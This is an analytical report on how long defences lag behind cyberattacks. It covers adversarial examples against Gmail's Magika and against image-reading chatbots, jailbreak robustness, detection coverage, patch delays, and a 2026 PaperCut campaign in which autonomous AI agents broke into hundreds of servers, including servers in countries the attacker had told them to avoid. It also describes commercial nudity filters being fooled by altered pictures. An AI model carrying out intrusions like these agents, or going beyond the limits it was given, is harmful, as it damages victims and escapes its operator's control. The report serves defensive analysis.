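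A 2021 contest provided similar evidence. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that security is a matter of cost. Attackers pick the cheapest method that works, and sensible developers don't pay for protection against unlikely attacks. A company's model is also usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that watches network traffic for intrusions. Outsiders normally can't see such a model's gradients or query it, and the paper argues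 that most defences against gradient attacks offer little benefit for their cost.

The argument explains the slow response well, but it doesn't show that nobody uses these attacks. An attack that fools a model leaves little trace, and the model's owner may take the failure for an ordinary mistake. The phishing sample could also have missed attacks, because it consisted of pages the model was unsure about. The model would confidently label a well-made adversarial page "harmless", so the page would never reach an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their own claim about real attackers, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

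Attackers do use simple evasion. The phishing pages came from criminals, and the attacker in Sophos' investigation improved malware by testing it repeatedly against security products. The Cylance bypass needed only text from a game. To measure the lag, an analyst has to choose one definition of the technique and keep to it. If it means altering an input until a model misjudges it, attackers have used it for years and the lack of a defence matters. The first criminal use has no firm date if the definition requires calculating the alteration from gradients.

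### Gmail's file sorter

The clearest case of a defence in a product is Magika, a small model that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file, so that a PDF, for example, goes to the scanner for PDFs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could fool Magika into sending malware to the wrong scanner. Across seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool the model 90% of the time, and the files still worked. With Gmail's permission, they also got one malicious PDF through the whole system to their own account, under somewhat artificial conditions.

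The attacker had the advantage here. Google had published Magika as open source and used the same weights in Gmail, so an outsider could calculate exactly which changes would fool it. Magika, which sorted the files, was also much easier to fool than the specialised scanner behind it.

The researchers first tried the standard remedies, such as retraining the model and keeping the new weights secret. An attacker who trained one substitute model and changed ten bytes then succeeded 35% of the time, down from 90%. Training more substitutes brought the success rate back up. The team therefore developed its own defence. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. Google deployed the defence in Gmail.

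Some of that improvement comes from secrecy, because the attacker knew the exact weights in the first test but not in the last. The researchers also say they wanted to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, not to solve the general problem. A company can achieve that narrower goal.

The lag in this case depends heavily on the start date. Google deployed the defence before the paper appeared in October 2025, so the lag from publication of this attack is negative. The lag from publication of the general technique is almost 12 years. The lag from the researchers' first success against Gmail would best measure Google's speed, but the paper gives no date for that or for the deployment.

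### Chatbots that look at pictures

Chatbots that accept images are new targets for the old attack. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using freely available image models, then gave them to commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. They deliberately used basic methods about ten years old. Most of the changes stayed within 8 out of 255, the limit RobustBench uses.

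In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of famous historical events and asked six models whether the events were real. The models called them fake in 37.5% to 100% of their answers. In another test, the researchers altered pictures of ten celebrities so that models would mistake each celebrity for another of the ten. Four models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended celebrity in only 22% to 54%. Two commercial nudity filters missed every altered picture in a set they had flagged before the changes.

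The attack often fails when a picture contains prominent text, because the models read the text correctly. An attentive user may also notice the changes, and the researchers chose suitable pictures by hand. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* warns that papers have exaggerated how well attacks work against commercial image services. That warning applies less here, because Zhang and colleagues tested the commercial models directly.

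Their results concern the models of early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced several of them. The safety training described earlier for jailbreaks would not help, because the model isn't breaking any rule when it answers honestly about an image it has misread. Zhang and colleagues see no satisfactory defence for the models and don't expect one soon. They instead suggest changes around the model, such as having it describe what it sees so that users can spot a mismatch, or having cameras sign their photographs cryptographically.

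On 3 February 2026, the researchers told xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, about the attack and offered to wait two months before publishing. They had received no reply when the paper appeared in May.

### A harder problem to declare solved

Rando and colleagues argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made the lag harder to end and harder to measure. For image classifiers, S in the adversarial training formula is an exact set of changes, and L is easy to calculate. A chatbot has no equivalent of S, because an attacker may type anything, and no agreed L, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Computers also find the worst image changes efficiently, whereas human experts still find many of the best attacks on chatbots. A developer who trains against attacks found by computer will therefore miss some of the most effective ones. Unannounced changes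 to hosted models also make tests harder to repeat.

Some researchers are more optimistic. A chatbot may be easier to protect than an image model in one respect, because certain answers, such as instructions for making explosives, are never acceptable, whereas the label "cat" is correct for some pictures and wrong for others. Newer models also resist more attacks than older ones did. Rando and colleagues accept that average resistance may be improving, but they see little improvement against the best attacks. A falling attack success rate is therefore evidence of progress, but it does not establish when the lag ends.

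The image problem is also hard. It is still open after more than a decade of work, even though it has a precise definition and a public leaderboard.

### Recording an open case

The record for adversarial examples needs several entries, because different end events have different answers. All of them start in December 2013.

| End event | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First paper devoted to a fast form of adversarial training | December 2014 | 1 year |
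| First version of adversarial training to hold up in the 2018 re-test | June 2017 | 3.5 years |
| Over half of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correct | 2019 | 5 to 6 years |
| Over 70% correct | 2023 | 9 to 10 years |
| Over 90% correct | Open in June 2026 | More than 12 years |
| Partial defence in one product (Gmail) | By October 2025 | Less than 12 years |
| General defence in chatbots that accept images | Open in early 2026 | More than 12 years |

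The open entries give the date of the last check. Recording "12 years" as a finished lag would imply that somebody solved the problem in 2026, and would distort any average that included it. Leaving the case out would be just as misleading, but survival analysis can include it as still open at the last check.

The chatbot entry is supported only up to the date of its last check, so an analyst should not extend it to December 2026 without testing the models that companies now sell. If the old attack still works, the analyst moves the date forward. If the attack fails, the case stays open until someone has tried an attack adapted to the new model, because a change in the model may have accidentally stopped the old pictures from working.

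It helps to define in advance when a defence counts as having caught up with an attack. For an image model, the condition might be that it classifies 90% of attacked images correctly, with each pixel value changed by up to 8 out of 255, after six months of independent attempts to break it. These figures are judgement calls, but fixing them beforehand stops a vendor from choosing an easier test later. The entry should also name the permitted changes, since a model that meets this condition could still fail when someone puts a sticker on a road sign.

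## Finding the step that causes the delay

Adversarial examples have had no general defence since 2013, so nearly all of their lag has been spent searching for one that works. For most other attacks, defenders complete every stage, from noticing the attack to installing a defence. To shorten the lag, a defender has to find out which stage takes the most time, because speeding up a short stage achieves little.

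### Noticing the attack

Nobody can start building a defence until someone notices the attack, and noticing it depends largely on whether security software is monitoring the device the attacker chose. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025, attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a victim's network before discovery, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got inside companies.

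Mandiant attributes the rise to attackers who establish themselves on devices such as routers, which usually lack the monitoring that ordinary computers have. One backdoor on such devices, BRICKSTORM, went undiscovered for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by then they can no longer tell when the break-in happened. The medians also exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet.

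These figures are for single victims. A technique's noticing stage ends when investigators at any victim recognise it as new, so the stage tends to be shorter when the attacker uses the technique more widely. Suppose every intrusion has the same small chance of discovery each day, and half go undiscovered for more than 122 days. If the attacker breaks into ten victims at once, the median wait for the first discovery is 12.2 days. An attacker who saves a technique for a few valuable targets can therefore use it for much longer than one who tries it on many.

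### Understanding it

Analysts may need only hours to work out how an attack operates, but the case can wait much longer before they look at it. *Security Stagflation*, from the US non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes reports of software flaws arriving faster than people can check them. It attributes the closure of programmes that handled such reports, including the one for cURL, a widely used file-transfer tool, to this backlog.

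Paperwork adds to the wait because many scanning tools rely on the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists a flaw only after other bodies have numbered and published it and NIST has analysed it. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* puts the average delay from first disclosure to listing at 15.2 days for flaws published in 2024 and 2025. Tenable sells a scanner and counted only flaws that its product covers, so the average for all flaws may differ. Defenders can avoid this wait by reading the software maker's own announcement.

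### Having any workable defence

Sometimes analysts understand a technique well and still can't detect it. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared the October 2022 detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with the 191 techniques then in MITRE's catalogue. Each product had at least one rule for 48% to 55% of the techniques. Together the three covered 138 techniques, or 72%, leaving 53 with no rule in any of them.

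The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of those 53 techniques to find out why, and sometimes found more than one reason. For 21, the suggested detection methods work badly, often because they would raise too many false alarms. For example, some malware checks that it has reached the right computer before acting, but many harmless programs gather the same information. Thirteen involve cloud servers and other equipment outside the computers that endpoint software watches. Eight take place on other people's websites, as when an attacker studies a company's social media pages. Only two had no apparent explanation.

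Faster analysis would do little to shorten the lag for most of these techniques. The lag will continue until products can observe more or someone stops the techniques another way.

CrowdStrike's sensor gained the ability to detect the abuse of named pipes six days before the first rule that used it, which followed on 5 March 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The review doesn't include the date when engineers began work on the sensor, which an analyst would need to measure this stage.

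### Testing for false alarms

Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work. If a product wrongly flags one harmless file in 10,000 and runs on a million machines that each receive 100 new files a day, it checks 100 million files and raises about 10,000 false alarms daily. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take about 833 hours, or a full working day for about 100 people.

Malware is rare, so false alarms easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million files are malicious and the product catches 950. Then only 950 of its 10,950 alarms (9%) are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the maker has to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 105,000 without missing any more malware.

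Confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes many harmless files. If a new rule flags none of 300,000, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. (When no files are flagged, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of files.) The rule's maker may finish this test quickly if it already has a large collection. But the calculation assumes that the collection resembles what customers have on their machines, and the collection won't include a payroll program that one customer wrote for itself. Some false alarms therefore appear only after release.

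Makers can reduce false alarms by writing exceptions. Carbon Black's rule for detecting attackers who erase Windows logs, for example, ignores two common harmless cases. Makers can also release a doubtful rule at low priority. When Virkud and colleagues counted only the rules that Splunk and Elastic rated as high-risk, coverage fell from about half of the techniques to about a quarter. A low-priority rule makes the date of the product's first rule earlier, but it protects nobody if the analysts never look at its alerts.

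Ignoring minor alerts has also become more dangerous. Attackers who specialise in gaining access often hand it to a second group, which may then install ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

### The test that CrowdStrike skipped

A defence maker in a hurry may be tempted to rely on tests of earlier updates, as CrowdStrike did before its faulty update of July 2024. Its rules for named pipes could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the sensor supplied only 20. Every test, and all four earlier rules of this kind, accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor never had to look it up. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

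An automatic checker had approved the rule because it also expected 21 values. CrowdStrike relied on that check, a stress test from March and the success of earlier rules when it released the update. The company released its sensor software in stages, starting with its own machines, but did not do this for content updates.

Testing the new file on a few ordinary Windows machines would almost certainly have exposed the fault within minutes. The incident is therefore a strong argument against skipping tests, but it doesn't show that tests need to be long. The update was also routine, so there was no emergency to justify the risk.

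The crash also delayed later defences. According to CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, CrowdStrike paused updates of this type and planned to resume them on 7 August. A rule that was ready on 20 July would have waited 18 days, much longer than a reasonable test would take.

CrowdStrike has since begun sending new content to a small group of machines first, then to wider groups if no problems appear. Customers can also choose where and when to accept it. That choice moves part of the delay from the maker to the customer, so a lag measured only up to the maker's release date leaves that part out.

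### Release

CrowdStrike's repairs after the crash show how much faster a software maker can release data than code. The company withdrew the faulty content in 78 minutes. It added the missing safety check to the sensor's code on 25 July and planned to make the corrected software generally available by 9 August, 15 days later.

CrowdStrike puts each new Windows sensor through a Microsoft certification programme, which has its own tests. Customers can then choose to stay one or two versions behind the newest, so a technique that only new sensor code can detect may remain undetected on their machines long after that code is released.

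### Installation

Software patches often spend longer waiting to be installed than in any other stage. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses scanner records from more than 13,000 organisations to track flaws listed in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025 the median time to patch such a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. They had fixed another 58% on some of their machines and left 16% unfixed.

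The 43 days run from when the scanner first detects the flaw to when every affected machine is repaired. The figure appears to include only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, so it is probably too low, like the 48-day antivirus figure.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a much lower median of 9 days from detection to closure, the same as before. Abbasi works for Qualys, a scanner maker that supplied more than a billion of the records. Both medians can be right, because the 9 days seem to describe a flaw on one machine, while the 43 days last until the organisation has patched its slowest machine. An attacker may need only one unpatched machine, so the longer figure is usually the better one for a security team.

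The same billion records show what share of cases remained open over time, counting each flaw on each machine as one case. After a week, 60% to 70% were still open in every year from 2022 to 2025. After four weeks, 35% were open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% seem likely to stay open indefinitely. The exact starting point is uncertain because Verizon describes the first week as starting at detection, whereas Abbasi starts the curve when the US catalogue lists the flaw.

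Patching slowed mainly because organisations had more of these flaws to patch. The median organisation had 16 in 2025, up from 11. A team that can fully fix 12 flaws a year can keep up with 11, but if it has 16, it ends the year four behind even at the same pace. Across the whole dataset, the number of cases rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year.

The evidence doesn't quite support Verizon's suggestion that the first-week figure may be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that no amount of effort will overcome. *Why Time Is Your Biggest Vulnerability in the AI Era* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that customers of the security-testing company Synack nearly halved their mean repair time for serious flaws in 2025. Synack has a service to sell, and its customers were fixing flaws that its testers had already confirmed, so other companies may not manage the same. But the result suggests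 that a team can work faster when somebody else has sorted out which flaws matter.

Which flaws a team patches first also matters. Verizon's analysis of about 1,000 flaws over six years found that the chance that a flaw will be attacked again drops by roughly half after 30 days without an attack, halves again by 90 days, and halves once more by about nine months. A team that starts with recently attacked flaws may therefore prevent more break-ins even if its median patching time stays the same.

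For some flaws, the delay in installing patches accounts for almost the entire lag. Verizon identified 991 catalogued flaws with recent attack activity, and attackers were using nearly half of them almost every day. About 80% of those frequently used flaws date from before 2024, so organisations had roughly two years to patch them.

### Flaws that scanners never check for

A company has to know which machines need a patch, and many use a scanner to find them. Sng (2026), in *62% of Critical Vulnerabilities Have Exploits Circulating Before Scanners Can Detect Them*, looked for checks from three large scanner makers, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7. Of 69,159 flaws published between January 2025 and April 2026, 54% had no check from any of them. The share was 55.7% for critical flaws.

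For flaws that had a check, the median delay was 2.7 days, ranging from 0.1 days for Tenable to 5.1 days for Rapid7. There was no median for all flaws yet, because more than half still had no check when the study ended.

The 54% probably overstates the danger to a typical company. About 40% of the uncovered critical flaws are in connected devices and small-office routers, which large companies rarely own, and another 30% are in little-used open-source software. Sng's company, Cogent, also promotes other ways of finding affected machines. The 62% in the title is hard to interpret because Sng describes it in one place as a share of the critical flaws that scanners cover and in another as a share of those with a known exploit.

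A company with a good scanner may still miss flaws that another scanner would find. The security company Intruder compared two scanners and found that Tenable's checked for 12,015 flaws that the free scanner OpenVAS did not, while OpenVAS checked for 6,749 that Tenable's did not.

### Reading the delay from dated records

To find the slowest stage, an analyst records when each stage ended and counts the days between those dates. The dates below are invented, but the 43 days for installation is Verizon's median.

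| Stage | Ended on | Days | Share of 71 days | Share of 28 days, if installation is immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing (first use on 1 March) | 21 March | 20 | 28% | 71% |
| Analysis | 24 March | 3 | 4% | 11% |
| Building a defence | 28 March | 4 | 6% | 14% |
| Testing and release | 29 March | 1 | 1% | 4% |
| Installation | 11 May | 43 | 61% | 0% |

Suppose a new tool cuts analysis from 3 days to 0.1. The total falls from 71 days to 68.1, a saving of 4%. If the defence runs on the maker's servers and protects everyone immediately, the total starts at 28 days and the same tool saves 10%. Halving the time to notice the attack would save 14% in the first case and 36% in the second. Even a tool that reduced analysis, building, testing and release to nothing would save only 8 days, which is 11% of the longer total and 29% of the shorter one. (The next section looks at how much AI speeds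 up these stages in practice.)

One attack can't show which stage is usually the longest, so the analyst should repeat the calculation for many attacks. Adding up published medians for the separate stages can give a figure far from the median total delay, because those medians come from different attacks and companies, and the attacks that take longest to notice may be the quickest to fix.

The records should also show when people began work on each stage. If a patch waits 30 days for approval and then takes two hours to install, a faster installer would save at most two hours, while quicker approval could save up to 30 days. If waits grow while working time stays steady, the team usually has more cases than it can handle.

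If nobody recorded when analysis ended, combining analysis and building into one stage is better than guessing the date. An unfinished case should count towards the stage where it is stuck. For example, if analysts understood a technique a year ago but still can't detect it, it has spent that year in the building stage.

### Who has a reason to hurry

Makers of security products will work hardest on the delays their customers can see, and customers can see very little. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used MITRE's catalogue to judge how well their security products worked. They also found 19 security companies that used the catalogue in their advertising. Twelve of the advertisements promoted results from a public test based on it. The test's organisers recommend studying how a product detected each step, but the advertisements mostly give an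 overall score.

Such scores can mislead, because a product counts as covering a technique even if it has only one rule for it. In the three products, 10% to 13% of techniques had only one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one popular technique. Virkud and colleagues also compared rules for 37 threats named in at least two products. They found that makers often assigned the same behaviour to different techniques, so a buyer could easily mistake a difference in labels for a difference in protection.

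A maker can raise its score by writing one narrow rule for a new technique, but not by spending the same time making an old rule work against variants. Scores like these therefore reward makers much more for shortening the lag to the first rule than for shortening the lag to coverage. Virkud and colleagues studied the rules, not the makers' decisions, so they didn't show that makers respond to this incentive. One maker did agree with them that the score is a poor measure of detection.

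Scanner makers have a similar reason to neglect some flaws. Sng explains that they prioritise software that many of their business customers use. Owners of cheap routers are rarely among those customers, so a check for flaws in those routers would bring in little money.

Customers have their own reasons to delay. An administrator will hear the same day if a patch stops the payroll system, but may never face any consequences for waiting. Often waiting harms someone else. Verizon found that 48% of breaches in its latest data involved a third party such as a supplier, up from 30% a year earlier. In a separate set of suppliers' cloud accounts, resolving half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months, and the people whose data those suppliers held had no say in the delay.

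The July 2024 crash also affected many people who had never chosen CrowdStrike. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update hit less than 1% of Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to the many critical services that CrowdStrike's customers run.

Large buyers can improve these incentives by asking for better evidence. Before renewing a contract, a buyer could have an independent tester establish when each product began to cover each recent technique. The buyer could also hold its own staff and suppliers to a deadline for installing a fix on 90% of machines, which would make installation delays as visible as delays by the product's maker.

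## Testing whether AI shortens the gap

AI can speed up attackers as well as defenders, so a faster defence doesn't always mean a smaller gap. To test this, an analyst measures two times from the same starting event, such as the publication of a flaw:

gap = time to working protection − time to working attack

The gap narrows only if AI saves defenders more days than it saves attackers, counting defenders' time until working protection is installed. Percentages can mislead here. Suppose attackers need 30 days and defenders need 50, a gap of 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time by 90%, to 3 days, and the defenders' time by 60%, to 20 days, the gap narrows to 17 days because the defenders saved 30 days and the attackers saved 27.

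### Time-to-exploit since 2018

Since 2018, Mandiant has measured how quickly attackers act by counting the days between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. The figures up to 2023 come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the later ones from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

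| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The mean time from patch to attack is negative, at −7 days, because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, as well as flaws they attack after the patch comes out. For example, if attackers exploit seven flaws 13 days before the patch and three flaws 7 days after it, the mean is −7 days. If AI then lets them attack those three on the day of the patch, the mean falls to −9.1 days. It would also fall to −9.1 days if attackers got no faster but software makers took three days longer to patch the seven zero-days. A falling mean therefore can't show whether attackers got faster or makers got slower.

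Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that, according to Synack, the time from a flaw's public disclosure to its first observed exploitation is now a matter of hours. This figure is very different from Mandiant's, but both can be right. In the example, attackers might exploit the three patched flaws within hours, and the seven zero-days would still make Mandiant's mean negative.

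The evidence for "hours" is thin, though. Synack (2026) describes its data as more than 11,000 flaws found in its customers' systems during 2025. Such data can show how quickly customers fixed the flaws, but not when criminals first attacked them.

Other publishers report different figures. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports that the mean calculated by Rapid7, another security company, fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days, which is still well above zero. The website Zero Day Clock measures the time from a flaw's appearance in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest sign of an exploit. It treats negative times as zero when it calculates its median, so the median can never fall below zero.

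jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) criticises that site in detail. Its author works on VulnDB, a commercial database of flaws, and so has a rival product, but the objections are easy to check. The site defines the end of its interval in one place as confirmed exploitation and in another as the availability of an exploit. Its headline fall, from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years, starts in 2018, when few organisations kept systematic records of attacks. The public numbering system for flaws also doesn't record when each flaw became public. One entry with a 1999 number describes a flaw that somebody disclosed in 1983.

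Such errors can cause an ordinary flaw to be counted as a zero-day. If the recorded disclosure date is a week late, an attack three days after the real disclosure falls four days before the recorded one. For 2024, Zero Day Clock counted 320 zero-days and VulnDB counted 89.

### A fall that began before AI agents

Most of the fall in Mandiant's series came too early for AI agents to explain it. The mean dropped by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023. The mean had already halved by 2021–22, a period that was almost over when ChatGPT was released. It turned negative in 2024, before attackers were using agents widely.

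The typical case turned negative even earlier. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant analysed for 2023, attackers had exploited 97 before a patch was available. That is 70%, so the median over all 138 would have been negative, although the published mean was plus five days.

The number of known exploited zero-days did not surge after that, as it might have if AI had helped attackers find more. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, tracked 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, though these counts leave out any that nobody detected. Kutscher also doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. The exploit for the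 system-administration tool, the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI, appears in Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* (2026).

The objection is convincing for the years up to 2025, but it can't settle what happened afterwards. The best evidence for 2026 is a campaign in which investigators recovered the attacker's records.

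### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is print-management software that many schools, companies and public bodies run on their own servers. In August 2026, attackers were combining two flaws in it. One let them change a server's settings without logging in, and the other let them use the altered settings to run their own code. Arctic Wolf (2026) dates the first detected attacks to 26 August, the day before PaperCut's maker warned its customers.

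The dates below come from watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* (2026), the log that GreyNoise (2026) published, and PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), whose dates are converted from Australian time. Both watchTowr and GreyNoise are security companies that run decoy servers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | Security companies detect the first attacks |
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its warning |
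| 27 August, 16:10 | First emergency patch, for versions 25 and 26 |
| 28 August, 10:42 | Second emergency patch, after watchTowr finds a way around the first |
| 28 August, 12:08 | Second emergency patch extended to version 24 |
| 30 August, about 18:00 | First attack on watchTowr's decoy servers |
| 31 August, 14:45 | Another attacker puts AI agents to work in an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:40 | The agents break into their first real victim |
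| 31 August, 21:00 | They control that victim's whole network |
| 1 September, 08:22 | Third emergency patch |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The agents begin the mass attack |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in |
| 10 September, 04:00 | Fully tested release |

*Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the earliest attackers mostly looked around. The security company Huntress found two victims, and in one case the intruders were active for less than two minutes. The second victim ran version 24, for which PaperCut had not yet released a patch.

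Early on 31 August, watchTowr recorded a person attacking one of its decoys. The first attempt failed because of a bug. The attacker fixed the bug, came back 52 minutes later and got in. They then read files one at a time, pausing to look at the results.

The AI-driven attacker started that afternoon. According to GreyNoise, this was probably a Russian speaker who used a DeepSeek model through Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. The agents downloaded PaperCut's warning and copies of the software from before and after the patch. They compared the copies and found what the patch had changed, and therefore where the flaws were. They built attack tools and tested them in a private lab while compiling lists of servers that looked vulnerable. They broke into a server in Australia 3 hours and 55 minutes after their workspace was created.

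The mass attack began the next morning with hundreds of agents. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. They eventually compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 servers, probably because so many schools and universities use PaperCut.

AI agents carried out nearly all the tasks autonomously, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions", according to a GreyNoise statement quoted in SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026). The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, but they broke into servers in several of these, including nine servers in South Africa.

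Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) adds detail from files the attacker left exposed on a server. The project's notes recorded finished work, unsolved problems and next steps, so a later session could continue from there. The tools could handle 200 targets at once and retry failed ones for up to 100 rounds. One summary sorted 291 failures by cause so the next round could deal with each cause separately. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly reduced the human work and that the campaign used no new technique.

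Several published measures of time-to-exploit give different results for this case. Measured from the first patch to the first detected attack, it is about −1 day, which Zero Day Clock's rule would change to zero. It is three days from the warning to the first attack on watchTowr's decoys, and four days from the warning to 31 August, when the US government listed both flaws as exploited.

### The part of the delay that AI removed

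The attacker compromised the first victim about 98.5 hours after the first patch. The attack began 94.6 hours after that patch, and the agents worked for less than 4 hours, or 4% of the total. A faster model could have saved only a few hours, whereas starting as soon as the patch came out could have saved almost four days.

AI therefore did the work of turning a patch into an attack that runs against hundreds of servers. It is hard to know how long the same attacker would have needed without AI. jericho.blog notes that some very powerful exploits used to take weeks to write. This one may have been easier, because other attackers were already using the flaws, Huntress had reproduced the attack by 30 August, and the AI-driven attacker searched for public exploits before building one. A skilled person might have managed the first break-in within days, but is much less likely to have broken into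 78 organisations in an hour by hand.

The speed probably mattered in this case. The agents attacked on the fifth day after the first patch. By 10 September, PaperCut reported that most customers had patched their servers or put them behind a firewall, and that reports of new break-ins had slowed considerably. An attacker who needed two weeks to prepare would have found far fewer open servers.

Faster patching would not have helped many customers, because PaperCut did not patch version 23 or earlier. About 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that Huntress was tracking ran those versions. Their owners had to upgrade to a newer version or cut the server off from the internet. Blocking outside access is much faster than upgrading, and PaperCut had told customers to do it in response to the attacks.

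### Why only 12 victims lost the whole network

Most organisations that use Windows manage their staff's accounts and computers through a central directory called a domain. An intruder with domain administrator rights controls everything in it. The agents gained these rights at only 12 victims, about 3% of the identified organisations. They collected some login details from 280 of the 440 servers, and deeper system secrets from 147.

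Breaking into PaperCut gave the agents access to one server. To go further, they needed another weakness in the victim's network, and GreyNoise saw three that worked. Some servers held login details for a privileged account, which the agents could reuse. Some networks still lacked patches for two Windows flaws from 2021. Other victims had installed PaperCut on the domain controller or ran it with a domain administrator's rights, so the agents needed no further break-in.

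GreyNoise takes this as evidence that ordinary precautions still work against AI agents, and Blackpoint Cyber's failure records partly support that view. In 60 of the 291 failures, the agents could run code on the server but could not create an administrator account. Windows refused permission in 19 of these cases, and at least 17 servers could not reach the domain. A web firewall from Cloudflare, a network-services company, blocked the attack on one other target.

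But 12 is a minimum, because the attacker hadn't followed up on every victim by the time GreyNoise last looked, and some victims went untouched for days after the first break-in. When the agents did take over a domain, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. A victim with one of these weaknesses would have had little time to respond, so the precautions had to be in place beforehand.

### More attacks, mostly of familiar kinds

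Other campaigns suggest that AI increases the number of attacks. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes Chinese-speaking attackers who used a framework called Cairn for 25 operations in August and September 2026. They got into, or took data from, 10 of the at least 19 organisations they targeted, often after typing little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Palo Alto Networks' researchers judged that autonomous AI had increased the number and range of attacks but not their complexity. In at least one case, people had helped by including the target's group passwords in the task.

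The agents can also fail completely. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign in which agents tried more than 460 targets and compromised none autonomously. The three confirmed victims were all compromised by hand. The agents' attempts failed only because the targets required a login or had an automatic-login setting switched off.

More volume could matter a great deal because attackers have never used most known flaws. Rapid7 (2026) confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity in 2025. That is about 0.3% of the 48,244 flaws of all severities published that year.

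Two plausible reasons why so few flaws get used lead to different forecasts. If attackers lacked the time to write and run more exploits, cheap AI labour should bring many more flaws into use. If most flaws are in obscure software or give an intruder nothing valuable, AI will change much less, because an attacker who already has a good way in doesn't need many worse ones.

Rapid7's count doubled in a year, from 71 in 2024, which fits the first explanation, but it could also have risen because researchers were watching more closely. Google's stable zero-day counts fit the second explanation better, but they cover a different kind of flaw. The PaperCut and Cairn campaigns used familiar weaknesses against more targets than a small team could have handled by hand, so labour was at least part of the limit.

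If labour was the main limit, time-to-exploit will understate the change. It records only the first attack on each flaw, so the figure for PaperCut would be the same without the agents. An analyst should also record how many flaws attackers use and how many victims they reach in the first week.

### Fixes written and fixes installed

Defenders have used AI mostly to find flaws and write fixes. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested both in its AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The competing systems had to find the flaws without human help and patch them without breaking the programs. The systems also found some flaws that nobody had planted.

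The contest tested whether a machine can do everything from finding a flaw to writing the patch. It didn't cover installation, because the flaws were planted and no customer was waiting for a patch. Its scorers also didn't have to account for unusual systems, such as a school's login system.

Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in real software. In 2025 Google credited it with helping to find a flaw in SQLite, a small database program, that attackers were preparing to exploit. The lag would be negative if the fix reached users before the attack did. But many other programs include SQLite, and the maker of each one has to send the corrected version to its own users, so for those programs the lag ends later than the date of SQLite's own fix, and on different dates.

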